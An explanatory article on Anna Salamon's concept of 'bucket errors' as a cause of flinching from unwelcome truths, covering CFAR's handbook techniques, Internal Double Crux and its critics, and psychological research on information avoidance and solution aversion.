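# Bucket errors: Anna Salamon's account of why people flinch from the truth

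## What is a bucket error, and why would it make someone flinch from the truth?

A bucket error is the mistake of treating several distinct questions as if they had to share one answer, so that evidence on one wrongly settles the others. Anna Salamon, a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), introduced the idea on LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in a post titled "'Flinching away from truth' is often about protecting the epistemology." LessWrong's *Bucket Errors*, the site's reference entry on the subject, dates the post to 20 December 2016. A flinch here is a quick, often unnoticed move away from information that feels threatening, and "the epistemology" is roughly a person's whole working system of beliefs. Salamon claimed that many flinches, possibly most, protect a person from a false belief that they would wrongly infer from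 an unwelcome fact. She based this on experience and introspection, without experiments.

CFAR is a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and decision-making. Salamon was its executive director until the end of 2016, then became its president (*Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*). The organization was active from 2012 to 2020, then went quiet until mid-2025, when it began preparing new workshops (CFAR, 2025). CFAR says about 1,900 guests have attended its programs of four and a half days or more. Several of its teaching concepts spread from those programs through the communities around LessWrong and AI safety. Its workshop handbook has a chapter on bucket errors.

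### The advice Salamon was revising

LessWrong's readers already took a stern view of flinching from the truth. They liked to repeat a line from the novelist P. C. Hodgell, "That which can be destroyed by the truth should be." The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI alignment research, has an entry for the line titled *Litany of Hodgell*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, quoted it in an essay on the virtues of a rational thinker, then told readers not to flinch from experiences that might destroy their beliefs. On this view, a flinch is a small failure of courage that willpower can correct.

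Salamon once held roughly this view herself. She disapproved of her own flinches, assumed they had no good purpose, and made herself think about the painful thing anyway. By 2016 she had come to think that doing this could leave a person with worse beliefs than before.

### The child who wrote "oshun"

Salamon makes her argument through a story about a little girl who wants to be a writer. The girl shows her work to her teacher, who tells her that she has misspelled "ocean" as "oshun". The girl says she didn't. The teacher explains why the word has a "c" in it, and when the girl denies the mistake again, the teacher turns to Hodgell, saying that noticing mistakes hurts but that whatever the truth can destroy should be destroyed. The girl bursts into tears, runs off and hides in the closet, where she repeats that she did not misspell the word and that she can too be a writer.

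The girl, not the teacher, raised the question of whether she could be a writer, and Salamon offers a model to explain why. In this model, a bucket is a place in the mind that holds one answer, and the girl has three questions in the same bucket: whether she spelled the word correctly, whether she can write, and whether she may pursue her ambition of being a writer. This did no visible harm while the answer was yes. But now that the teacher has shown her she misspelled the word, she can't accept the correction without also answering no to the other two questions.

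She needs three separate buckets. Then her answer about spelling can change to no without changing the other two answers, and she can learn the word and go back to her story.

But suppose she takes the teacher's advice before she has the extra buckets. She forces herself to look at the mistake, and her answer changes to no for every question that shares the bucket. She now knows how to spell "ocean" but also believes that she must stop trying to be a writer. Willpower changed what was in the bucket without giving her new ones, so she replaced a trivial error with a serious one.

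CFAR's handbook chapter *Bucket Errors* retells the story of a pupil named Sally and explains how her bucket formed. Sally's teacher likes her papers and puts star-shaped stickers on them. At first Sally doesn't file these experiences anywhere in particular. Later, probably without noticing, she links several of them, begins to track the idea that she is good at writing, and puts more and more of her experiences in the same bucket. But the bucket also has other labels on it, which becomes a problem when a paper comes back without a star.

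CFAR insists that "the flinch is not the error". The error is in how Sally sorted the questions, and the flinch is an emergency stopgap which that sorting made necessary. If the three questions must share an answer, she does better to plug her ears than to conclude that she will never succeed as a writer. But she would do better still to separate the questions.

Salamon gives similar examples involving adults, which are slightly fictionalized composites except for the ones about herself. Adam, who is on a diet, cuts Betty off when she starts to tell him about studies suggesting it has health risks, because he needs to stay motivated. Don is reluctant to question his belief in God because he might have to conclude that morality has no point. Each man protects something arguably worth having by avoiding information about something else. Sometimes people don't flinch and instead accept the mistaken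 conclusion. Salamon suspected that this had happened to adults who decided after failing a quiz in second grade that they had no business liking math, though she admitted she was mostly guessing.

### X implies Y

The handbook also states the model in propositional logic. Let X be "I misspelled the word" and Y be "I cannot be a writer".

1. The person's mind stores "X implies Y", often without the person's knowing it.
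2. Evidence for X arrives and threatens to force the conclusion Y.
3. Some part of the mind registers the threat, and Y is unacceptable.
4. The person denies X, and leaves "X implies Y" standing.

The bucket error is the stored belief that X implies Y. X doesn't actually imply Y, or does so only weakly or in combination with other things, so the person should discard that belief.

This formulation came from a comment that Issa Rice, a reader who posts as riceissa, left under Salamon's original post. After the handbook chapter appeared on LessWrong in July 2022, Rice asked its author about the comment. The author called it an apt summary and, with Rice's permission, added it to the chapter.

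In a 2019 addition to the comment, Rice observed that the pattern is basically the philosophers' joke that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens, with some extra emotion. Modus ponens is the inference from X and "X implies Y" to Y, as in "I misspelled the word, so I can't be a writer." Modus tollens is the inference from "X implies Y" and the falsity of Y to the falsity of X, as in "I can be a writer, so I didn't misspell the word." Both inferences are valid, so the girl in the closet is reasoning correctly from the false premise that misspelling the word would mean she can't be a writer.

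A third move is to accept X, deny Y and reject the implication. Another LessWrong commenter gave this the mock-medieval name "modus delens". The girl needs to make this move, but the teacher's lecture can't get her there, because everything the teacher says about "c" and "e" is evidence for X. While she still believes that X implies Y, more evidence for X, such as a dictionary entry, only makes it harder for her to deny Y.

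### How much should one misspelling matter?

"Only weakly" can be given a number. The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Say the girl gives a probability of 0.9 to "I can become a writer". Say also that 95% of children who go on to become writers misspell words like "ocean" at her age, and that 99% of other children do. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

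P(writer | misspelling) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.855 / 0.954 ≈ 0.896.

So the mistake is evidence against her becoming a writer, but it should lower her 0.9 probability by less than half a percentage point. CFAR allows for such evidence in its handbook, where the ideal picture might include "little pipes between the buckets" to let relevant information through. With one bucket, the two questions share an answer, so her 0.9 falls to zero. She is in effect replacing the 95% in the formula with 0%, as though no future writer ever misspelled such a word. For her probability to fall even to 50%, the figure for future writers would have to be about 11%.

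With the same numbers, if she denies the mistake, she is wrong about one word and keeps her confidence at 0.9 when it should be 0.896. If she accepts the mistake with her single bucket, she is right about the word but wrong about her future by nearly 0.9. Of these two options, denial leaves her beliefs much more accurate overall, so a flinch can protect a person's beliefs taken as a whole.

In other cases, the two questions are more closely connected. Carol, another of Salamon's characters, is afraid to notice a potential flaw in her startup in case she loses the ability to try full force on it. One reader objected that whether the startup is flawed and whether to keep trying seem to belong together, since a fatal flaw is a good reason not to try. That is fair, but questions in separate buckets can still affect each other. Separating them lets Carol find out whether there is a flaw, and how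 bad it is, before she decides what to do about the company.

### The patch that spoils the program

None of this makes the flinch a good method, as Salamon explains with an analogy in her first footnote. In 2008 she was trying to save money, wanted a pizza, and caught herself wanting to buy it *very quickly*, before she could notice that it would cost anything. Buying it was not necessarily a mistake. As she reconstructed it, part of her saw this but expected that if she stopped to think, she would get stuck on "no pizza" even if pizza was the better choice. So that part tried to help by getting her to buy the pizza before she could think.

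Salamon compared this to a temptation she knew from programming. A programmer tests some code with an input of 0, knowing that the output should be 7, and gets 5. The programmer is tempted to add "+2" to the program. That would make the output for 0 correct, but the fault that produced the 5 would still be there, and the added 2 may make the output wrong for every other input.

Changing her beliefs about her finances to get one pizza would be a patch of this kind. It might give the right answer that evening but damage later decisions that depend on the same beliefs. Salamon thinks the main harm of flinching and rationalizing is the mess they leave in the code, more than whatever the person was trying to get at the time. The girl's denial is a similar patch. It protects a reasonable output, "I can be a writer," by corrupting a belief about spelling that she will need the next time she writes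 about the sea.

### Buckets or arrows?

Some of the first readers accepted the phenomenon but disliked the bucket picture. One argued that Salamon should have drawn a causal diagram, with an arrow from "spelled oshun wrong" to "I can't write" and another from there to "I can't be a writer". Arrows show what leads to what, which a bucket leaves out, and each arrow is a claim that a person can examine and try to falsify. The reader also pointed out that when people ask themselves what would be so bad about knowing X, they usually answer "because then Y", which is already an arrow, so the bucket picture discards information they already have.

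Another reader described the beliefs as a tree. Under "I must have spelled oshun right" was the fear of not being able to write, and on a separate branch were the beliefs that only stupid people misspell common words and that nobody likes stupid people. A single bucket would hide that second branch completely. This reader generally had to deal with every belief beneath an irrational one before being able to let go of it.

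The reply was that the girl may not have three causally linked beliefs. The causal chain could be a justification that someone constructs afterwards, when she had only a vaguer sense that these things go together. If she has never perceived "I misspelled a word" and "I can't be a writer" as two thoughts, she can't inspect the link between them. On this account, noticing that there are several thoughts is a large part of correcting the error.

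The pictures also differ in that an arrow points one way, while a shared answer works in both directions. Rice thought the link didn't have to be causal but did need some direction. "X implies Y" has one, so a spelling mistake can prove that the girl can't write, but a correct spelling can't prove that she can. A bucket allows both inferences. One of the vignettes in CFAR's handbook looks more like a bucket. Kieran comes to work in new clothes, is delighted when one colleague praises them, and later becomes distraught when another grimaces briefly. If "is my outfit good?" and "am I good?" share an answer, both reactions make sense. An arrow from "bad outfit" to "bad person" explains only the second. It seems reasonable to use buckets to describe the state in which a person hasn't yet told the questions apart, and arrows to check the links once they have.

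### Older relatives

People had described similar mistakes before. LessWrong's editors compare bucket errors to equivocation, in which someone shifts between two senses of a word during an argument. They also list as related "fallacies of compression", Yudkowsky's term from a 2008 post for failing to notice that one mental label covers several different things. The girl in Salamon's example compresses three questions into one. Salamon added the connection to motive, using this compression to explain why an otherwise sensible person would resist a plain fact and why resisting it might do some good.

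One commenter thought the bucket vocabulary was unnecessary because the post was really about conflation, and proposed a title with the claim that flinching from truth "is often caused by internal conflation". Salamon agreed that this would have been much better, or at least that it was closer to what she believed after some years of reflection.

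## What can a person do on noticing a flinch, and what did CFAR teach?

Salamon's own remedy is to find out what a flinch is protecting before trying to get past it. When she notices an aversion to a piece of accurate information, she does roughly the following.

1. She asks herself what would be bad about taking it in. Usually she gets a concrete answer, for instance that she would have to feel bad about all the time she could have saved.
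2. She lists the decisions that the information doesn't force.
3. She promises herself that she can take the time to get those decisions right, even after she has considered the information.
4. She checks whether taking it in is still aversive. If it is, she goes on breaking the aversion into smaller pieces and dealing with each.
5. Once the aversion is gone, she thinks the matter through bit by bit.

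One of her examples is a suspicion that she has filled in some forms wrongly. She would rather not look, because she assumes that if they are wrong, she'll have to redo them. But whether the forms are wrong and whether to redo them are separate questions, so she can check and still decide not to redo them. Allowing herself that choice is no more careless than not checking, since she wouldn't redo the forms in that case either.

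Salamon credits Yudkowsky with a similar ritual for choosing an apartment. The renter does the math, including the value of the time spent commuting, and then, if the math gives the wrong answer, does the right thing anyway. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one apartment rents for $2,000 a month with 20 hours of commuting, and another for $2,300 with 4 hours. At $25 an hour, the totals are $2,500 and $2,400. A renter who loves the first apartment but feels bound to choose the lower total has a reason to fudge the hours. If the renter is free to take the first apartment anyway, that reason disappears, and an honest calculation shows that the preference costs $100 a month.

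Salamon says she can generally finish her procedure and take in the information a few minutes later, "at least now that I have enough introspective skill", so a beginner may need longer.

### The button and the countdown

If no answer comes at the first step, Salamon sometimes imagines a magic button that will make her take in the information. She reaches toward it and tells herself that she really will press it after counting down from three, unless there are objections. She usually then gets a brief flash of worry, a word, or an image.

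If the flash is only a wordless aversion, she stays close to the feeling and tries out guesses about its cause, looking for one that "resonates" or briefly makes the aversion more vivid. For example, she might ask whether the problem is having to redo the forms, decide it isn't, and then ask whether it's embarrassment. She refers readers to *Focusing*, by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, for fuller instructions. Focusing is his practice of attending to a vague bodily feeling and searching for words that fit it.

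One reader of her post was put off by what looked like mysticism in Gendlin's book, which seemed to locate unconscious knowledge in the muscles and bones. Another replied with an example from writing. A writer often knows that a sentence isn't quite right before knowing why, tries other phrasings, and recognizes the right one when it comes. Focusing applies the same trial and error to an unexplained reluctance, and a person can use a tight throat or a sinking stomach as a clue without believing that the body stores unconscious knowledge.

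### Why she had to be willing to buy the pizza

Much of the technique's effect comes from the promise in the third step. When Salamon caught herself rushing to buy the pizza in 2008, she promised herself that she would get it if she still wanted it after thinking it through. Her resistance to thinking it through vanished immediately.

As long as part of her expected that thinking would lead to "no pizza", she could get a pizza only by not thinking. Once thinking could also lead to pizza, she had no reason to hurry.

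She therefore has to keep the promise. If she had thought it over, still wanted the pizza, and refused it because of her budget, she would have saved a few dollars but trusted the same promise much less the next time. This is why, in her second footnote, Salamon rejects the obvious rule of thinking the matter through and then doing the best thing. She wants a rule that, if she follows it reliably, "will allow information to flow freely within my head". If she doesn't let herself pursue a want openly, she expects to pursue it without admitting it to herself and to distort her beliefs in the process. So she'll sometimes buy a pizza that a stricter budget would have ruled out, and she considers the clearer thinking worth the money.

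Salamon gives this as one reason for distrusting the goal of maximizing everyone's well-being with no special weight for oneself or one's loved ones. A person with that goal has decided in advance against many of their own wants, and so has a motive not to notice facts that would call for a sacrifice. When she was a child, part of her wanted to give some of her allowance to poor people, but she was afraid to consider it because the theory that everyone matters equally might oblige her to give away all of it.

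Salamon's pizza promise settled what she would do if she still wanted the pizza. She promises less when the information might upset all her plans, and reminds herself that she can decide not to rethink them, "if that's actually better". Without that condition, the promise could be a bad one to keep. If the studies about Adam's diet showed a serious danger, he would have to reconsider the diet, even if he had promised himself to stick to it.

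### The class and its four prompts

CFAR also taught bucket errors at its workshops. The print edition of its *Participant Handbook* (2021), written mainly by former CFAR employee Duncan Sabien, lists the subject sixth of thirteen core classes, between Focusing and Double Crux, a technique for two people who disagree. CFAR grades its confidence in each class on a five-step scale from "Preliminary/tentative" to "Established and confirmed". It rated bucket errors "Mixed", the second-lowest grade, which is for classes that combine established research with more speculative material.

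The established part is question substitution, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied, in which people swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. For example, someone asked whether a plan is likely to succeed may instead answer whether they can imagine it succeeding. CFAR says that the bucket idea itself "has no formal research behind it" but resonated with a majority of alumni. The research on substitution only partly supports the idea. It makes it plausible that a pupil would answer "am I a good writer?" by way of "did I spell this correctly?", but it doesn't establish that she denies the spelling mistake to avoid making that substitution.

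The handbook chapter has four prompts.

- On flinching from information, ask what would be bad about taking it in.
- On thinking "if A is true, then B will be true too", ask how strongly A really indicates B.
- When a piece of information seems to force an action, remember that one can often accept the information and still not take the action.
- When the distress seems to come from a need for consistency, question the need. Someone who refuses to apologize because they feel no regret might ask whether an apology really requires regret.

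The first and third are Salamon's procedure in brief. The second adds a test of the link itself. A 2017 essay by the handbook's author had already covered this at more length. It told readers to spell out the feared conclusion and its opposite, then ask how well the incoming information distinguishes between them. For the child who misspelled "ocean", the essay recommended showing her a typo in a printed book, or her favorite author's account of making mistakes in first drafts and rewriting them. Either would be evidence against the belief she needs to lose, that real writers don't misspell words. The essay admitted to some handwaving about how the new buckets then appear.

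Sabien's handbook opens with a warning that it is reference material for people who have attended a workshop, and that CFAR doesn't really know what happens when others practice from the text alone.

### A bucket for "am I well-liked?"

A person can also have too many buckets. CFAR imagines its pupil Sally putting each criticism of her writing in a separate bucket, so that she never sees a pattern and the criticism never affects her ambitions. Someone who had learned only to separate questions could easily make this mistake.

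CFAR gives the real example of a workshop graduate who was looking into their social anxiety and low self-esteem. When they asked themselves whether they were well-liked, nothing came to mind. They had dozens of small buckets for particular people, interactions and compliments, but none for the general question, so no compliment ever counted toward an answer. They made an effort to collect these experiences in one place, and reported a meaningful improvement in mood and self-esteem. This is one person's report, but it explains why CFAR advises people to think about which buckets they have, rather than simply to make more.

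### Does CFAR still teach it?

CFAR's new workshops apparently don't teach bucket errors as a separate class. Before the November 2025 workshop, CFAR's first mainline workshop since 2022, Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) listed seven classic classes that it would probably include, among them Focusing but not bucket errors. *More details on CFAR’s new workshops* (2025), published after the workshop, gives a fuller list of eleven classic items, including Focusing and Double Crux but again not bucket errors. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (2026), which announces the workshop of 30 September to 4 October 2026, names four classics followed by "etc.", so it doesn't show whether bucket errors will be taught.

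CFAR did return to the related idea of question substitution. The November workshop had a new class on it, focused on judgments of other people. Participants noticed which easy questions they were using to judge someone, scored the person on them, and then checked the result by talking to the person.

### Arguing with oneself on paper

Internal Double Crux is the last core class in Sabien's handbook and has the lowest confidence grade, "Preliminary/tentative". A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. In ordinary Double Crux, two people who disagree look for a shared crux to investigate together instead of exchanging conclusions. The internal version treats a conflict within one person as a disagreement between two sides that each know something the other doesn't. The handbook's example is someone who wants to take up running but also never wants to leave the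 couch.

1. **Find an internal disagreement.** It may be a "should" that runs against what the person is doing, a step toward a goal that feels useless or unpleasant, or something they secretly believe but feel they aren't supposed to.
2. **Name two sides.** The names should describe each view as it feels from the inside. "I deserve rest" will do, but "I'm lazy" won't, because it takes the runner's side before the discussion has begun.
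3. **Look for the cruxes.** The person chooses which side goes first by asking which feels more impatient, and which they are more inclined to dismiss. Speaking for that side, they explain why it matters, what the other side fails to understand, and what would go wrong if the other side always had its way. Then they change sides, check whether any of this rings true, and answer in the same manner.
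4. **Resonate.** They keep alternating, with each side summarizing the other, until both have absorbed the reasons for the other's conclusion. They then put the resolution as an if-then statement and check for unspoken hesitations.

The version on LessWrong has stricter rules. The person writes the exchange down, makes one point per turn, and must begin each turn by acknowledging some truth in what the other side just said. If a side has no words, the person may scribble instead. The handbook recommends setting aside 30 to 90 minutes for the first few attempts. The outcome is supposed to be open, so the would-be runner may end up happy to run or drop the plan.

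If one side feels unsafe even to think about, Sabien suggests a preliminary round between "it's okay to think about this" and "no, it's not". This suits a flinch well. Adam, on his diet, could begin by speaking for the side that doesn't want to hear about the studies, and would presumably discover that he was guarding his motivation. Salamon gets the same answer by asking what would be bad about knowing.

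However, the handbook's instructions for this round don't mention bucket errors, so applying it to bucket errors is an inference. The chapter on bucket errors refers readers to Focusing, to looking for cruxes, and to Goal Factoring, in which a person works out what an action is for and looks for better ways to get it. The chapter doesn't mention Internal Double Crux, but the AI safety researcher Alex Turner combined the two ideas in a dialogue with himself that he later published.

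### Turner and the internship

Turner had applied for an internship at CHAI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley. He started with the thought that if he didn't get it, he would feel terrible, because a rejection would mean he didn't have much promise as a researcher. He called his two sides Realist and Fire.

Speaking as Realist, he argued that anyone good enough to eventually work at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would easily get this internship, so a rejection would suggest that he was overrating himself. As Fire, he granted that a rejection would be evidence that other people were currently more promising, but he called Realist's main point "a total buckets error". He argued that promise isn't fixed, and that he had been studying AI safety for only a few months in his spare time, while the successful applicants might have had a year or more. He had also since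 fixed one of the main problems that came up in his final interview.

Unlike the girl with the spelling mistake, Turner could accept the unwelcome fact and give it some weight as evidence while rejecting the conclusion he had attached to it.

The conversation then moved to a deeper worry, as CFAR says these dialogues usually do. As Realist, Turner asked whether good progress was enough when there might not be much time. As Fire, he admitted he was scared too, and proposed that they stop making themselves feel grim in proportion to how bad things looked. Realist felt guilty about that, and a third voice, Concern, feared they would become callous. Fire replied that they could stop feeling bad and still fight just as hard. Turner doesn't call this a second bucket error, but it looks like one, since he had been treating "do I feel awful about the danger?" and "do I care about the danger?" as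 the same question.

The exchange took about two minutes, half in words and half in feelings. Turner reported that within two weeks he had used the technique to solve a range of long-standing problems, including a belief that he was worth less than other people and a phobia of bees and flies. As far as he could tell, the changes were permanent, and he understood that this much success was unusual. He later added that within a year or two he could no longer resolve internal conflicts this way, and he didn't know why. He doesn't say whether the old problems returned.

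### The advantage of being good with words

Salamon, who developed Internal Double Crux, came to doubt it. She had modeled it partly on how mathematically minded people read a textbook, where they accept that a proof is sound but keep questioning themselves until they see why the theorem has to be true. In *Comment reply* (2022), which she labeled "personal guesswork", she suggested that people who used the technique had often ended up "overpowering less verbal parts of their mind" with verbal arguments, including mistaken ones. She thought it had often helped people convince themselves of things they had an ulterior motive for believing. She also admitted featuring it prominently in some workshops largely because it seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously.

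Her main example is a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly doing direct work on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about this. He went back to the work and burnt out badly again a year or so later. Salamon says she has several similar stories about other people and topics.

Bob's case is relevant to flinches because they are often wordless. A person who argues fluently against a reluctance they can't put into words may be gritting their teeth again while believing that they have listened to it. Bob's reluctance also seems to have rested on a real link, since going back to the work did lead to burning out.

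One user of the technique was puzzled by Salamon's account, having learned the opposite in class. The user remembered the instructors telling people to be open to either outcome, not to let the verbal side give the nonverbal side a stupid name, and to let the nonverbal side express itself in its own way, often through imagined scenes. The user had spent little time on cruxes and most of it listening to both sides, after which the right outcome was usually obvious. This class and the one on Focusing had first taught the user to listen to nonverbal parts of the mind.

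The handbook's author also defended the technique. He said Salamon had gone on to develop a separate version while he kept teaching the simple one. He had taught it to well over a hundred people, seen it help more than a dozen of them a great deal, and heard no negative reports. But Bob would also have given a glowing report at any time before the second burnout, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence. The author also conceded part of Salamon's point. He thought some people without enough skill at Focusing take in all of the verbal side's concerns and perhaps 30% of the other side's, and believe they have finished.

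CFAR stopped teaching Internal Double Crux at its mainline workshops shortly before pausing the workshops in 2020, and hasn't brought the technique back. The reason given in *More details on CFAR's new workshops* is that the technique is "often harmful for growing intact who-ness". CFAR explains this term with words like pride, spark and authorship, and admits it can't yet define it.

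## Is this really why people avoid unwelcome information?

Salamon's post makes three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

- People store distinct questions as one, so evidence about one of them wrongly changes their answers to the rest.
- Many flinches, possibly most, are attempts to avoid the mistakes that this would cause.
- As long as the questions are stuck together, flinching is better than forcing oneself to look.

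A psychologist could show that people conflate questions by measuring how far a would-be writer's confidence drops after a spelling mistake and comparing that with how far it should drop. The claim about "many" or "most" flinches needs a count from a sample of ordinary flinches, and some way of telling what each one was for. Showing that flinching is better would require comparing people who looked at the unwelcome information with similar people who didn't, and checking everything they ended up believing and doing.

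Salamon admitted that she was mostly guessing, and CFAR had no formal research to support her model. No published experiment appears to test the model itself, though psychologists have tested some similar ideas.

Salamon's claim that people conflate questions is the easiest of her claims to believe. One of her readers recognized the girl's reasoning from *Feeling Good*, David Burns's self-help book on cognitive therapy. The book describes a therapist, Art, who panics when a patient criticizes him, because he thinks the criticism shows how worthless he is. Cognitive therapists have names for such leaps, including overgeneralization and labeling, and teach people to write them down and answer them. But Art immediately believes the criticism and everything he thinks it implies, rather than denying it. So people might make this mistake constantly and still flinch from the truth for other reasons.

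Salamon came to prefer a proposed title that attributes flinches to "internal conflation." Her original title describes flinches as protecting a person's beliefs. The proposed title leaves this out, and a flinch could come from conflating two questions without doing the person any good. Salamon didn't explain why she preferred the new title.

### When the feared consequence is real

The reader who objected to the example of Carol's startup found the spelling example too easy to learn from and Carol's too hard. Even if Carol keeps the flaw and the decision about the company in separate buckets, she may still not want to look for a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fatal one. Then looking has a 20% chance of ending a project she loves, however well she separates the two questions. Separating them can only relieve her of the fear that she'll lose heart even if there is no fatal flaw.

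The same reader asked about a smoker who avoids reading about the health risks because they don't want to quit. The reader suggested that such a person might have less reason to flinch if they let themselves believe "I should not smoke" and carried on smoking. Another commenter replied that this would damage the smoker's sense of "should", and proposed three beliefs instead: smoking is bad for my health, smoking is worth it on balance, and I should do what is worth it on balance. The smoker can then read about the risks with an open mind. If the news is bad enough, they may decide that smoking isn't worth it, but they won't have given health "an undeserved veto".

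This works for someone who trusts themselves to act on the result, which the reader didn't. They had never smoked, but they expected that if they did, they would keep smoking even after concluding that it did them net harm, so they would rather not learn about the harm or how hard it is to quit. Such a smoker has already separated the questions, and would avoid the information because it would make them unhappy and they don't expect to use it.

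A third commenter knew before he lost his religion that he would also lose most of his social life and the respect of most people who knew him, and would have to make large changes in how he lived. He couldn't prevent any of this. He thought a flinch was better described as serving a goal, which could be almost anything, than as protecting a person's beliefs. Salamon's method is to look for a way to accept the truth and still reach the goal. He thought there often is one, but not always.

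CFAR's handbook has a similar story, which it treats as a bucket error. Parker, a longtime atheist, has found friends and a sense of purpose in a local worship group, and is about 10% of the way to converting. When a horrified sibling demands the reasons, Parker dodges the conversation. CFAR thinks Parker is wondering "can I be a part of this social network?" while part of Parker's mind tries to answer "is Christianity true?" instead. That may be right, since Parker's pastor seems happy to talk openly with a doubter. In a stricter congregation, Parker would be in the same position as the commenter, and the reluctance to discuss the evidence might look the same from outside.

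Some truths also lower a person's opinion of themselves. Salamon could check her forms by allowing herself not to redo them, but one commenter pointed out that a person might regard leaving known mistakes in place as a moral failing. Permission to leave them wouldn't help that person, who also needs some ability to look at painful things. Another reader described a "common bucket error" of their own, a reluctance to search the literature for a research idea they hoped was original. But if someone else has published the idea, the reader really has lost the chance to be first. The mistake would be to also conclude that the idea is no good or that there's nothing left to add.

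Salamon said only that many flinches fit her model, so a few exceptions don't refute it, but they do make it harder to test. Almost any real loss can be exaggerated, as when "I will lose these friends" becomes "I will never have friends". An interviewer who looked for a false link after every flinch would probably find one, whether or not it caused the flinch. To test the model fairly, researchers have to specify beforehand which links are mistaken.

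### Health results that oblige people to act

Psychologists use the term information avoidance for choosing not to learn something that is available and may be useful. It is common. In a nationally representative survey of 3,630 people, 39% said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. On one standard account, people fear what the information will do to their beliefs, feelings or freedom to act more than the information itself. Salamon's model is compatible with this, but she adds that people are often wrong about what the information will do.

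Howell and Shepperd (2013), in *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, focused on freedom to act. They began with surveys in which people explained why they had avoided medical tests. Some South African sex workers had avoided HIV screening because a positive result would oblige them to give up a source of income. Some immigrants in Belgium thought they would have to report a positive result to the government, which could jeopardize their citizenship applications. In a sample of Nigerian women with a suspicious breast lump, the main reason for not seeing a doctor was fear of having to undergo a mastectomy.

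The lump is a difficult case for the claim that flinching is better than looking. Suppose a woman avoids the doctor because she treats "should a doctor examine this?" and "must I lose a breast?" as one question. This is very like a bucket error, since the lump may be harmless and she could refuse surgery in any case. She avoids concluding that she must have the operation by staying at home, but if the lump is cancer she may die of it. The girl who hides in the closet risks misspelling one word and protects an ambition. CFAR's judgment that the girl does better to plug her ears is reasonable for her, but it depends on the stakes and doesn't apply to everyone who conflates two questions.

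Howell and Shepperd distrusted self-reports, so they ran three experiments on undergraduates. An experimenter in medical scrubs told the students that they were completing a survey for the university hospital. The students watched a video about "TAA deficiency", a disease the researchers had invented, and answered questions that a computer could use to estimate their lifetime risk. They could choose whether to see the estimate. State law supposedly required anyone who saw a high estimate to take a definitive test within two weeks. The researchers varied how unpleasant the test or the treatment would be.

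| Students | Milder version | More onerous version | Declined to see their risk (milder, more onerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 women | Test is a cheek swab | Test is a cervical examination | 45%, 66% |
| 82 women | Cheek swab, no mention of treatment | Cheek swab, with pills for an unspecified period as treatment | 43%, 67% |
| 66 women and men | Treatment is a daily pill for two weeks | Treatment is a daily pill for life | 21%, 52% |

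All three differences were statistically significant, though the samples were small. The two versions didn't differ in how serious the students thought the disease was or how worried they were about getting it. That counts against the simplest emotional explanation, that the onerous version made the disease itself more frightening. But the students could still have dreaded the examination.

These results show that people avoid information that would commit them to something unpleasant, but not that those people are confused. The researchers had told students that a high estimate would make a cervical examination compulsory, and that they could escape it by not looking at the estimate. A student who didn't want the examination therefore had a sound reason not to look.

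A bucket error is a slightly more plausible explanation in the experiments with pills. The law, as the researchers described it, required only the swab. Students would take pills only if the swab came back positive and they then accepted treatment, so anyone who thought "if I look, I'll be taking pills for life" was skipping two steps. Some students may have thought this, but the paper doesn't report any question about what they expected to happen. In the first experiment, 45% of the women turned down an estimate that could commit them to nothing worse than a cheek swab, so many of them must have had some other reason.

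### Does thinking about one's reasons help?

Salamon's procedure starts with asking what would be bad about knowing, and something similar has worked in experiments. *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* reports that people were more likely to choose to learn their risk of type 2 diabetes if they first completed a questionnaire about their motives. In a second study, which a third replicated, people were more willing to learn their risk of cardiovascular disease after listing and rating their reasons for seeking or avoiding it.

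This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the procedure, but it is weaker evidence about why the procedure works. Participants thought about reasons for both seeking and avoiding the information, so the exercise may simply have reminded them that the information was useful. None of them had to separate one question from another, which is the step that should matter according to Salamon's model.

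Self-affirmation is an alternative remedy in which people affirm their self-worth before they face a threat, typically by writing about a value that matters to them. It doesn't address the feared consequence. *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* reports that this made participants less likely to avoid learning their estimated risk of a fictitious medical condition. In another of the paper's studies, affirmation eliminated the extra avoidance usually seen when a result might oblige people to do something they don't want to do.

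The unwanted obligation was the same with or without the affirmation, so a fixed response to that obligation can't explain the extra avoidance. A supporter of the bucket model could say that participants had linked the result to the question "am I all right?", and that affirmation gave them a separate answer to it. But people who feel good about themselves may also be able to put up with more bad news, whether or not they had conflated anything.

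### Denying a problem because of its solution

Research on politics provides a closer parallel, because there the link does look mistaken. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often deny a problem because they dislike the solutions that usually come with it. They tested this in four studies, three about Republicans' skepticism toward environmental science and one about crime. In one experiment, self-identified Republicans and Democrats read a proposed solution to global warming along with a statement on warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. According to the science news site IFLScience, 22% of Republicans who read about taxes or regulation agreed that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected, compared with 55% of those who read about new technologies promoted through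 the free market.

Liberals did something similar in the crime study, where supporters of gun control became more skeptical about a problem when its solution conflicted with their views. Troy Campbell told Duke Today, in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), that logically a proposed solution "should not influence one's belief in the problem". This is almost exactly Salamon's complaint about buckets. Whether the planet is warming and whether to raise taxes are separate questions, but the Republicans seem to have based their answer to the first on their answer to the second.

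Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. As they noted, people might oppose the policy because they doubt the problem, or doubt the problem because they oppose the policy. Surveys alone can't show which, so Campbell and Kay's experiment is useful here. They changed only the proposed solution and found that participants' stated belief in the problem changed.

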